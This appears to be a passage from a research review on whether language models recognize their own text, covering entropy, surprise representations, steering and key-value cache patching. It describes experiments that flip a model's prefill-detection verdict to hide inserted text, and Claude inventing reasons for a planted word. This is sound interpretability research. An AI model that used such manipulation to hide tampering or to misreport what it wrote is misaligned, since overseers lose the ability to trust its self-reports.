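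Some of the evidence in Zhou and colleagues does point to a distinction between self and other. In two-dimensional plots of Qwen's activations, asking who wrote the text separated Qwen's own texts more clearly from the rest, while human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart. A feature for "mine or not mine" would produce this pattern. A classifier built only from a model's own texts and ChatGPT's could also distinguish the model's texts from those of other models. But the plots used t-SNE, which can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups, and a classifier that had learned only the model's style could also distinguish its texts from those of other models.

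### Whether the output layer loses the information

Zhou and colleagues argue that the models fail to report what their activations contain because the information is lost when a model turns its final activation, *h*, into token probabilities. The model first gives each token *i* a score called a logit, *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the token's vector and *b*ᵢ is its bias. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Zhou and colleagues say that this step can't be reversed and that the matrix of token vectors has limited rank, so the probabilities must contain much less information about authorship than *h* does.

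The mathematics doesn't support such a large loss. For any two tokens *i* and *j*,

log *P*ᵢ − log *P*ⱼ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*h* + *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ.

The full set of probabilities therefore determines every difference between logits, though not a constant added to all of them. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so these differences give far more equations than unknowns. Unless the token vectors fail to span all 4,096 dimensions, an observer who knew the weights could recover *h* from the probabilities, up to rounding error. The probabilities can thus contain practically as much information about authorship as *h*, though never more.

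Considering only "Yes" and "No" discards far more information. Their relative probability depends on one number, (*w*(Yes) − *w*(No))·*h*, which measures *h* along a single direction out of thousands. If the activations for a model's own texts and for other texts differ only in directions perpendicular to this one, a probe can separate them perfectly while the answer stays the same. Zhou and colleagues scored only the printed answer, which also omits how confident the model was.

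As evidence for the loss, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the model's word probabilities differed between groups of texts. The differences were clear when the model only read a text, but fell sharply when the prompt also asked who had written it. They would fall even if no information were lost, because a yes-or-no question limits the likely answers. After reading a text, a model could continue in many ways, and the likely continuations depend on the text. After a yes-or-no question, nearly all the probability goes to the same few words. A small but consistent difference in the probability of "Yes" could still identify the author.

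Qwen was right only 31.9% of the time against Llama, so reversing every answer would give 68.1%, slightly more than the classifier's 65.7%. This assumes that nearly all of its answers were a valid yes or no, since other replies would also lower the score. If that holds, information about authorship did affect Qwen's printed answers, but it made them wrong more often than right.

A model may misidentify a text's author because it has mistaken beliefs about who writes what. In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined, models seemed to treat GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and often attributed high-quality text to them. Such a model could detect every feature of its own style and still attribute the text to a more famous model.

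### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can find information in activations that has no effect on what the model does. In a strict sense, the final activation contains nearly everything about a text, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same one, even in an untrained transformer. A successful probe shows, more specifically, that a simple rule can extract the information. But the researchers supply that rule and the labels needed to learn it, and the model may have nothing equivalent. Ardoin and colleagues cite a similar finding that simple probes can detect whether a statement is true even when the model's final answer is wrong.

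To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for concepts that models infer from their prompts in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They first found a set of directions in the middle and late layers that represents these concepts consistently across contexts. They then used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether an input affects the output through a particular internal component, and concluded that the models use these directions.

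For authorship, the experiments with the self-recognition vector come closest to testing whether the model uses what a probe detects, but that vector may largely represent the model's verdict. Neither Ardoin and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether changing the information their classifiers read would change the model's judgment. They could do so by giving the model a human text, replacing the model's activation along the probe's direction with the value from one of its own texts, and asking it who wrote the human text. If the model became more likely to claim the text as its own, it would be using at least some of what the probe detects.

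A negative result would be harder to interpret. The probes by Ardoin and colleagues worked at nearly every layer, so if researchers changed the information in one place, the model could recover the original from other directions or from the text's tokens at a later layer. Researchers would have to change it in many places at once, which could damage the model's behavior for other reasons.

The model may also use this information to predict the next word rather than to judge authorship. Style helps with prediction because a sentence in the BBC's style will probably be followed by another like it. Training a model to predict the next word would therefore encourage it to represent the differences between human and machine prose, even if nobody ever asked it who wrote a text.

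## The internal representation of surprise and its effect on output entropy

If a model uses clues about authorship mainly to predict the next word, recognition might show up in its predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that large chat models predict more confidently when they read their own answers than when they read another model's. They traced part of this effect to a representation of surprise in the residual stream. A model can therefore represent internally the likelihood that an experimenter calculates from outside, and steering that representation changes the model's predictions. It is less clear whether this should count as recognition.

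### Confidence while reading

G. and Lindsey measured output entropy, the spread of the model's next-token prediction, at every position of a text. Unlike perplexity, the entropy at a position does not depend on the token that actually comes next. Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, so its entropy at that point is low. If the next word is "Lyon", to which the model gave 0.1%, the surprise is 6.9 nats and the text's perplexity rises, but the entropy at that position stays the same. "Lyon" can affect entropy only at later positions, where it is part of the context.

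In the earlier two-token example, the three authors' texts differed in perplexity but had the same entropy, because the model's distribution never changed. In a real model, a difference in entropy between two texts means that the preceding words have changed how concentrated the model's next-token distribution is.

### Five models read one another's answers

G. and Lindsey had five instruct models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What is consciousness?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Llama then read all the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and without any chat tags. Its average entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

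G. and Lindsey repeated the test with each of the five models reading answers from all five, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama's low entropy on its own text therefore can't be explained only by a style, such as short, formulaic sentences, that makes the next word easier for any reader to predict. If that were the whole explanation, all five readers would have had their lowest entropy on the same author's answers.

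The design also accounts for longer or blander answers, which would lower entropy for every model that reads them, not just the one that wrote them. Some models are more confident than others on any text, but the design only compares texts read by the same model.

The table rules out a general difference in difficulty, but a text can still be easier for its own author to predict, as in the likelihood account. The table also can't show whether a model responds to the predictability of its own text, its style, or something else about it. Its values are averages over only 20 questions, all of which invite encyclopedia-style answers.

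Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy on these answers regardless of who wrote them. This is further evidence that the instruct model's answers are not easier to predict in general. It doesn't show that base models lack the effect, because the base model wrote none of these texts. G. and Lindsey did test a base model from another family, OLMo-3, on its own writing and found essentially no gap.

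### How large the difference is

G. and Lindsey also report a far larger contrast. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median entropy was 0.02 nats when it processed its own chat answers and 1.74 nats when it read ordinary web pages without chat tags. A model has an entropy of 0.02 nats when it gives one token a probability of about 99.7% and another token the rest, while 1.74 nats corresponds to an even choice among five or six tokens.

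The two conditions differ in more than authorship. The chat answers also follow a question, are enclosed in chat tags and share a uniform explanatory style, while the web pages include varied text such as forum posts and product listings. The comparison between models, which keeps the questions and format fixed, gives a much smaller gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters, and almost no gap for the smallest models.

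G. and Lindsey write in their abstract that on-policy entropy is "3-4×" lower than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes", but they don't say which comparison gives this ratio. The two medians differ by a factor of 87, so it can't come from them. The smallest models showed no gap between their own answers and other models' answers, so the ratio can't describe that gap at every size either. For the largest models, a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats would be a three- or fourfold difference only if their entropy on their own text averaged 0.2 nats or less, which is possible.

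The most likely source is another measurement, in which five instruct models each held conversations with a small Qwen model that played the user. All five had significantly lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. But these turns differ in role as well as authorship, because users ask questions while assistants explain. The ratio therefore does not isolate the effect of authorship.

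### A curve for surprise

To test whether a model tracks surprise, G. and Lindsey recorded Llama's activations at layer 21 of 80, grouped token positions by how surprising the incoming token was, and averaged the activations in each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from the least to the most surprising tokens. Curves also appeared for other quantities, including the entropy of the next-token prediction and running averages of entropy over nearby tokens. The base model had these curves too.

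The curve at layer 21 suggests that the model has at least a rough estimate of surprise, even though it can't access its finished predictions. But the curve alone doesn't prove that the model compares each token with its earlier prediction. A model that represented only word frequency would also produce an ordered curve, because rare words tend to be surprising and common ones unsurprising. A stricter test would sort occurrences of the same word by how surprising each one was in context.

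The directions of these curves depend on what the model is reading. On web text, the instruct model's curves pointed in similar directions to the base model's, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 for all but one quantity. On the instruct model's own answers, the similarities were slightly negative, between −0.06 and −0.38. It is less clear how much of the curves' shape stays the same when their directions change. On a measure that ignores rotation and runs from 0 to 1, G. and Lindsey report values of 0.2 to 0.5 in their main text, but at least 0.79 for six of eight quantities at layer 21 in an appendix.

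That comparison changes the model, the format and the author at once, so G. and Lindsey added a control. The same instruct model read conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The two sets of curves were still nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the model represents surprise and entropy differently depending on whether it is reading its own text.

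Of their evidence, this comes closest to an internal distinction between own and other. A more ordinary explanation is that different kinds of words may be surprising in the two sets of conversations, for example a choice between two near-synonyms in Llama's own turns and a clumsy phrase in the small Qwen model's. The average activations would then point in different directions because the words differ. Comparing two halves of Llama's own text with each other, and the texts of two other models with each other, would show how much the curves rotate when ownership stays the same.

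### What one token does to the next prediction

G. and Lindsey suspected that a model becomes more confident after unsurprising input. They first had the base version of Llama, which has no post-training, continue web pages at different temperatures. At *T* = 1, its entropy stayed roughly flat as the text went on. At lower temperatures, where sampling favors predictable tokens, the entropy fell, meaning the model became more certain. At a high temperature, the entropy rose.

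They then changed one token at a time. In a fixed context, the model's prediction has entropy *H*. They appended a token to which the model had given surprise *S*, and measured the entropy *H*′ of the following prediction. They did this with tokens from twenty different ranks, from the most likely down to much less likely ones. In one of their examples, the most likely token was "were", and "lived" and "built" were possible but less expected. Since the rest of the context was identical, any difference in *H*′ had to come from the appended token. The results roughly followed a straight line:

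(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *b*.

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (*S* − *H*)/*H* is the relative excess surprise, which is how far the token's surprise *S* exceeds its expected value *H*, as a fraction of *H*. The coefficient *a* measures how strongly the change in entropy depends on this excess. If the token is sampled from the model's own prediction, *S* equals *H* on average, so the excess averages zero. The intercept *b* is therefore the average relative change in entropy after one such token.

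Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so *H* is 0.90 nats. The table uses *a* = 0.5 and compares *b* = 0 with *b* = −0.4. These values are illustrative, not the fitted ones.

| Probability of the token | Surprise *S* | Relative excess surprise | *H*′ if *b* = 0 | *H*′ if *b* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.43 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
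| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.24 |

With *b* = 0, entropy falls after the most likely token and rises after the other two, and its probability-weighted average over the three stays at 0.90. With *b* = −0.4, entropy rises only after the least likely token, and the average falls to 0.54.

G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three conditions: the instruct model in 20 chat contexts, the same model in 50 contexts from web pages, and the base model in the same 50. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three. The intercept *b* was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the model became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

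The chat intercept may be due as much to position as to format. G. and Lindsey describe the chat contexts as ending where the answer begins, so the appended token would be the first of the answer (though their "were" example looks like the middle of a sentence). *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* notes that the first token of an answer is uncertain under any prompt, so entropy would tend to fall after it in any case. The web contexts had no such starting point. The intercept also can't stay strongly negative for long, because if every token cut entropy by 40% on average, entropy would drop from 0.90 to under 0.01 nats within ten tokens. Fitting the same line in the middle of long answers would show what the chat format itself contributes.

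The positive sensitivity *a* suggests how likelihood could produce the differences between models. In a model's own text, the excess surprise averages zero, or less if the sampling temperature was below 1. In another model's text, it should usually be positive, because the other model chooses tokens that are less probable under the reading model. Each such token slightly raises the reading model's entropy.

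However, this can't be the whole explanation. Llama's base version is about as sensitive to surprise as its instruct version, so a base model should also be more confident on its own writing, but OLMo-3's base model was not. Either the effect of *a* alone is too small to notice, or post-training adds something else.

Excess surprise also fades as a model reads more of an author's text. Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question as characters such as a noir detective, then had it read the answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. At first, the average surprise was two to three times as high as under the character's own prompt, but the difference narrowed considerably within about 80 tokens. If surprise explains the gap between a model's own answers and another model's, the gap should shrink in the same way over a long answer.

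### Steering surprise and entropy

To test whether the representation of surprise changes output entropy, G. and Lindsey steered Llama along the curve. They subtracted the average activation of all groups from the average of one group, and added half the difference at each of layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high-surprise groups raised output entropy, and steering towards low-surprise groups lowered it.

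The decrease in entropy is more convincing than the increase, because almost any large disturbance of a model's activations can make its predictions vaguer, but few will make them sharper. The curves from the instruct model's own answers and those from the base model both worked, although they point in nearly unrelated directions, so a rotated representation of surprise can still have the same effect on the model's confidence.

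Steering along the curve for entropy itself barely changed output entropy. G. and Lindsey moved activations towards groups whose predictions had entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the model had used this representation to set its confidence, output entropy should have changed by about the same amount, but it changed by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 nats on web text. Steering towards surprise groups over a comparable range changed output entropy by roughly the full amount.

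The entropy steering covered only layers 4 to 20, while the surprise experiment intervened in layers 21 to 39 as well. The entropy steering was three times as strong at each layer, so insufficient strength probably doesn't explain its failure. But the model's confidence may be determined in layers 21 to 39, or later layers may overwrite an early change.

Other directions based on entropy have effects. Rahn et al. (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, averaged activations with weights that depended on entropy, and used the result to reliably make a model's choices more varied when it acted as an agent. Asvin G.'s entropy direction, which could make Llama claim or deny nearly any summary, comes from the same Llama model that G. and Lindsey studied. He built it from the uncertainty of the prediction one step further ahead, and about 90% of its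 effect remained when he kept only the part that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. The direction that failed encodes the entropy of a single prediction. A record of how uncertain the context has been may be more useful to a model than a copy of its current uncertainty, which its output already expresses.

### Whether lower entropy is recognition

G. and Lindsey call the lower entropy a sign of implicit recognition, meaning recognition that appears in a model's predictions without the model having to state anything. *AwarenessBench* defines self-recognition as the ability to associate one's own outputs with oneself. The entropy results show that a model responds differently to its own outputs, but not that it associates them with itself.

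A model can become more confident after predictable input without representing any author. After three lines of a neatly formatted list, it can be fairly sure how the fourth will begin, and this helps prediction whether or not the list has an author. The base model's behavior at low temperatures fits this description, and G. and Lindsey do not claim that the model recognizes anything. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which are dedicated to adjusting confidence. They change how spread out a prediction is while hardly favoring any particular token directly, and they could do this without any information about who wrote the text.

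Famous passages also show that low entropy doesn't always lead to a claim of authorship. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads them with very low entropy but almost never claims to have written them. G. and Lindsey ask how a model would tell its own text from memorized text when it is confident about both. Their best candidate for an answer is the rotation of the curves, which they could test by checking whether the curves for memorized passages line up with those for the model's own text or with those for web text.

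G. and Lindsey could compare averages for the same 20 questions, but a model reading a single answer cannot. An entropy of 0.3 nats might mean that the model wrote the text, or that another model wrote it about an easy topic.

Some evidence connects the representation of surprise to claims of authorship. Asvin G. took 100 texts by Llama and by humans and compared the probability that Llama claimed each text with the readings of various probes on its activations. A layer 15 probe for a running average of surprise had the strongest correlation, about 0.58 in absolute value, which would account for about a third of the variation. By comparison, the correlation between perplexity and the answers of the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct was near zero. Part of the 0.58 correlation may only reflect the difference between the two groups of texts, since human texts could be both more surprising and easier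 to disown for other reasons. Asvin G. interprets the modest correlations and the strong effects of steering as a sign that several partly redundant signals contribute to the answer.

On present evidence, "sensitivity to its own text" is a safer description than "recognition". G. and Lindsey leave open how a model computes and encodes whether it is on-policy. They suspect a mixture of strategies, such as detecting its own style or the character traits of its default persona, and comparing the text with what it had intended to say. They also do not know how the representation of surprise changes output entropy, or what else contributes to the difference in entropy.

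To test whether surprise alone explains the lower entropy, researchers could sample a model's own answers at a somewhat higher temperature, until the model assigned them the same surprise as another model's answers to the same questions. If its output entropy were still lower on its own answers, something besides surprise would have to be involved, and a representation of its own style or of itself as author would become more plausible. If the gap disappeared, the lower entropy would come from predictable input, which the likelihood account explains without any representation of an author.

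## Detecting inserted text by comparing it with a stored intention

After a model reads a question, and before it begins to answer, its activations may already contain information about what it will say. If the answer then begins with something else, someone may have inserted that text. A model asked about the answer it has just given may therefore have a clue that it lacks when it judges an anonymous text. G. and Lindsey found evidence that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compares the answer with this earlier information, and Lindsey found similar evidence in several Claude models. In both studies, "intention" means only this information.

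Comparing an answer with the stored intention is closer to a likelihood judgment, because an answer that departs from the plan was improbable. However, the model could judge the topic of the whole answer at once, without adding up how improbable each word was. The comparison doesn't require the model to represent its own style, or itself as an author.

### How early the model settles on a topic

G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The other named a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Other pairs named topics such as hockey, mercury and Socrates.

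G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt from the instruct model and its base version. In all eight domains, the instruct model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's, and its answers covered fewer topics in total. G. and Lindsey call the spread over topics semantic entropy, to distinguish it from the spread over next tokens.

A narrow range of topics doesn't prove that the model chose one before its first token. It could begin every answer with "One food I find interesting is" and pick the food only at the next word. G. and Lindsey cite a study by Dong and colleagues in which activations recorded before an answer began encoded properties of the whole answer, such as its length. To test whether the model chooses a topic in advance, G. and Lindsey also started its answer on a topic it had probably not chosen.

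For this test, they took the first few words of the model's own answer to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after either that prompt or the open prompt. The model continued the answer ten times in each condition, and they measured its output entropy from token 6 to token 300. In all eight domains, entropy was higher after the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses the two conditions, but the abstract and the figure caption agree on this direction.) The model's own words therefore made it less confident when they didn't follow from the prompt.

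G. and Lindsey attribute the higher entropy to a conflict with the planned topic, but the prefill's phrasing may also have contributed. In one of their transcripts, the model begins its answer to a similar open prompt with "The concept I've chosen to explain is", so "Haggis is" would be an odd opening even if the model had been about to choose haggis. Testing prefills that keep this phrasing but use the model's favorite topic would separate the two effects.

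In the base model, entropy was lower when the prefill followed the open prompt. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows an otherwise unconstrained range of answers. This doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the prefill "Haggis is" names the topic whichever prompt comes before it. The reversal shows, however, that open prompts don't make every model less certain about what follows.

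### Patching the key-value cache

The next experiment depends on how attention carries information between tokens. At every position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The score

*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ

determines how strongly position *i* attends to an earlier position *j*. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and position *i* receives the weighted sum of the values. An example comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes a passage about "Aunt Sally" by repeating the name "Sally". When they removed the information that "Sally" was an aunt's or uncle's name from the relevant keys, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

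The keys and values at a position stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Later tokens get all their information about earlier ones from this cache. Researchers can overwrite the entries for a prompt to change the information later tokens get from it, without changing the words of the answer. G. and Lindsey had given the two prompts in each pair the same number of tokens, so they could swap the entries.

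They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, check its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". They then used the cache to change the verdict in both directions.

To make the model falsely report a prefill, the researchers first let it answer an open prompt, such as "Think of a food", freely. If it wrote about pizza, it would normally give the correct verdict, "NOT PREFILLED". But when they replaced the cache entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", the model reported a prefill even though it had written the whole answer. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to start the patch, and in five when the patch started at the first token.

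To hide a real prefill, they inserted text about haggis after the open prompt and again supplied the entries for "Describe haggis", which now matched the answer. They tested the five domains where the model reliably detected short prefills. Without the patch, the model gave "PREFILLED" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. With it, the probability fell below 0.01 for food, sport, art form and technology, and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

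The patch worked even when it started only as the model began to analyze its answer. By then, the model had already processed the answer with the original prompt in its cache, so it had registered any surprise at the inserted words before the patch began. The verdict still changed, so the model must have used the prompt's cache entries again during its analysis. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to give a verdict.

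Each domain had several chances to succeed, because success at any patching time counted, and G. and Lindsey describe no control that used entries from an unrelated prompt. Still, a general bias towards either verdict can't explain both results, because a mismatch made the model report a prefill and a match made it deny one.

It is less certain that the model compares the answer with an intention, because it could be checking whether the answer fits the question. The prompt's cache entries contain the question itself as well as any plan for answering it. After the first patch, the later tokens are in effect computed as if "Describe haggis" had been followed by an answer about pizza. Even a reader who had never planned an answer would find this suspicious, and the same reader would find text about haggis a natural answer to "Describe haggis".

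The model's explanations don't settle this. Its instructions were to look for unusual phrasing, abrupt changes of style and an unfamiliar voice. In one transcript without a patch, it correctly flagged a prefilled answer about the color blue because the opening seemed "more poetic than my usual tone". But the patch could reverse a verdict without changing a word of the answer, so the model can't be relying on style alone.

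### Planting a word before the answer

An earlier experiment by Lindsey avoids part of this problem because the question stays the same and only the activations change. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

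Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the inserted answer. The vector was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. Since the model was about to discuss bread, the vector should resemble an intention to do so. With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly less likely to disown the word. It sometimes also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

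The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. Two controls support Lindsey's interpretation:

- Adding the vector for a different random word did not reduce the disowning rate as much as adding the matching one.
- Adding the matching vector only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect, so the vector doesn't simply make the model more willing to accept "bread" when asked about it.

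Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and variants of them trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many others showed smaller ones. The small reductions may be partly noise, because each model's score was its largest reduction across five injection strengths and many layers. If a model disowned 90% of the words with or without the vector, the difference between two sets of 50 trials would have a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the largest of many such differences would be well above zero by chance.

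In Opus 4.1, the vector worked best when injected slightly past the middle layer. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected concept, and it detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That ability peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, at a layer where injection did not make the model accept inserted words. Noticing an injected concept and recognizing inserted words therefore probably use different mechanisms.

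Later criticism concerns the other experiment, in which models report injected concepts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four open-weight models often reported an injected concept when only the prompt was unusual. They argue that such reports may reflect a general ability to detect anomalies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without being able to tell which concept it contained. Anomaly detection doesn't explain the prefill result well, because the effect depended on whether the injected concept matched the inserted word, and because a model that merely detected something unusual should have become more likely to disown the word.

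Lindsey suggests that attention heads make the comparison. The query could represent the word in the answer and the key the intended word, so that a match produces a high score. He did not identify such heads in this experiment. He also allows that the model might consult a finished intention, work out the likely answer again from the sentence, or do something in between.

The injection doesn't fully separate these possibilities. It changed the activations on the sentence, so it may have linked the painting to bread. A model that computed its answer afresh from those activations would then also treat "bread" as plausible. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly during the injection, but the sentence's associations could have changed anyway. Injecting the vector only at the last token before the answer would target an intention more precisely.

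### Whether the comparison depends on surprise

G. and Lindsey also tested whether prefill detection uses the representation of surprise that affects output entropy. At each layer, they calculated the attention output twice, once with the original cache entries for the prompt and once with the patched ones. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, is what the patch contributes directly at that layer. They split it into two parts:

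Δ = *P*Δ + (Δ − *P*Δ),

where *P* projects onto the subspace spanned by all their curves for surprise and entropy. For example, if Δ were (3, 4) and the first coordinate were the surprise and entropy subspace, the two parts would be (3, 0) and (0, 4).

Adding only the part of the patch inside the subspace did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the patch's full effect. G. and Lindsey conclude that the comparison between the plan and the answer does not rely on the representations of surprise and entropy.

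The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the split restricts only what attention brings in from the prompt, not what later layers do with it. The incoming information presumably identifies a topic, such as haggis, and there is little reason to expect the model to store a topic in directions that represent surprise. Later layers could then compare the topic with the answer and register the mismatch as surprise, and the experiment would give the same result. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the surprise and entropy subspace from the residual stream throughout the analysis and check whether the patch still changed the verdict.

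### A possible reconciliation

G. and Lindsey propose that separate mechanisms could explain two earlier findings that seem to conflict. In Wataoka and colleagues' study, perplexity influenced the preferences of several judges. But it hardly predicted the authorship answers that Ackerman and Panickssery could control with the self-recognition vector. Both findings could hold if surprise affects a model's predictions but its explicit reports about authorship depend on something else.

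The proposal is plausible, but the earlier findings don't fully fit it. Wataoka and colleagues' judges stated which answer they preferred, so the effect of perplexity was not limited to output entropy. G. and Lindsey also did not test whether prefill detection uses the self-recognition vector that Ackerman and Panickssery found. Even if explicit detection does not depend on surprise, it may not use that vector.

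Newer models also show a gap between how they react to inserted text and what they report about it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted text that supported or opposed its choice. Across models and conditions, a model's accuracy in identifying inserted text barely correlated with how often it abandoned the position in that text (*r* = 0.08).

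Explicit detection does not appear to rely mainly on a stored intention. If it did, text that contradicted a stable preference should have been much easier to detect. Opposing text multiplied the odds that a model would abandon the inserted position by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model. But it significantly raised the odds of detection in only three of the four models that detected insertions better than chance, by factors of 1.7 to 3.7. An unfamiliar style affected whether a model reported an insertion more than opposing content did. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's follow-up question to ten open-weight models and found that they disowned inserted harmful text largely because they would normally refuse to write it. Models can therefore detect inserted text in several ways, including by comparing it with an intention.

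### Inserted answers and anonymous texts

The experiments on inserted text can't show how a model answers ordinary questions about authorship. In a prefill test, the model can compare its answer with information from earlier in the same conversation. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the text appeared in a new conversation, so the model had no earlier plan to compare it with.

A model that has the original task could form a new plan. Given a news article and a summary of it, the model could work out roughly what it would have written and compare that with the summary. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognized its long continuations about as well without the original text and instructions as with them. Without them, it had no task from which to form a plan, so it must have used something in the continuation itself, such as its style or how predictable it was.

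There is also evidence that explicit answers about anonymous texts are not separate from entropy. Steering along Asvin G.'s entropy direction strongly affected such answers in the same model that G. and Lindsey used for the cache experiment. This doesn't contradict the cache result, because the model may use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But a separation from entropy found in prefill detection may not apply to judgments about anonymous texts.

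A direct test would project the surprise and entropy subspace out of the same model's activations while it judges whether it wrote anonymous summaries. If it still recognized its own summaries equally well, the proposed separation would extend to ordinary questions about authorship. If its accuracy fell while its other abilities stayed intact, surprise or entropy would be contributing to its explicit answers.

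## What post-training, size and persona contribute

A model reads little or none of its own text during pretraining, so if it has a representation of its own writing, it probably learned that representation in post-training. Comparing base and post-trained models should therefore help to show whether recognition relies on likelihood or on such a representation. But the comparison is hard to interpret because post-training also changes a model's style, confidence and ability to answer questions.

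### What the base model gets wrong

On the four datasets that Ackerman and Panickssery used, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 48.5% to 50.3% in the individual format, while the instruct version scored 52.3% to 65.8%. In the paired format, the base model could barely tell its own texts, or the instruct model's, from human ones.

A base model can be scored even if it doesn't print sensible answers, but it will still score 50% if it doesn't connect the question with any property of the text.

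The base model's paired answers were not random, however. On CNN and XSum, it did worse with the original texts than with the trimmed ones, partly because its own texts were longer and it attributed the longer text to the other author. The instruct model attributed the longer text to itself, which was usually right. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that both versions detected the length difference, but only the instruct model had learned that it tends to write at length. They therefore suggest that its use of length may be real self-knowledge.

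Post-training could also have taught the instruct model to prefer longer answers, and models tend to identify text they prefer as their own. Length misled the instruct model on Dolly, where the human answers were longer. It should not have made this mistake if it had learned the usual length of its own answers to such requests, so at best it had learned a crude rule about length.

The base model's activations lie slightly further along the self-recognition vector when it reads the instruct model's texts than when it reads human ones. But this difference doesn't correlate with the base model's answers, and projecting the vector out doesn't change them. The model thus seems to learn to distinguish assistant-like from human prose in pretraining, and to connect that distinction with its answer to "Did you write this?" in post-training. The projection result is weak evidence that the connection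 comes from post-training, because the vector came from the instruct model and the base model may use other directions.

### Recognition across training stages

G. and Lindsey looked for the stage of post-training where the entropy gap appears. They used OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. Each checkpoint read its own answers and those of five other instruct models. In the table, "elsewhere" means in the user's turn or without chat tags.

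| Checkpoint | What the latest stage trains | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Predicting the next token of a large corpus | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | Lower | Higher |
| Direct preference optimization | Making the preferred answer of a pair more probable relative to the rejected one | Lower | Lower |
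| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Producing answers that pass an automatic check | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

Surprisingly, the gap appears before reinforcement learning, the only stage in which the model learns from its own answers. The earlier stages, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, train on off-policy text. A model therefore doesn't need to train on its own output to become more confident when reading it.

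G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect builds on itself. Post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own text there contains more unsurprising tokens, and these make its next predictions more confident still. Sharper predictions could also set a model's own text apart from another model's. Suppose a sentence can continue in two ways, and two base models prefer different ones, each by 60% to 40%. A model's average surprise is then 0.67 nats on its own text and 0.75 on the other's. If post-training sharpens both preferences to 90% and 10%, the averages become 0.33 and 2.08. The gap grows from 0.08 nats to 1.76 without either model reading its own writing. Real models agree on most tokens, so their gap would be much smaller.

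This would also explain why the effect starts in the assistant's turn, since post-training usually trains only on the assistant's words. It doesn't explain why preference optimization extends the effect to other formats. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on preferences may generalize more widely than training to predict text accurately.

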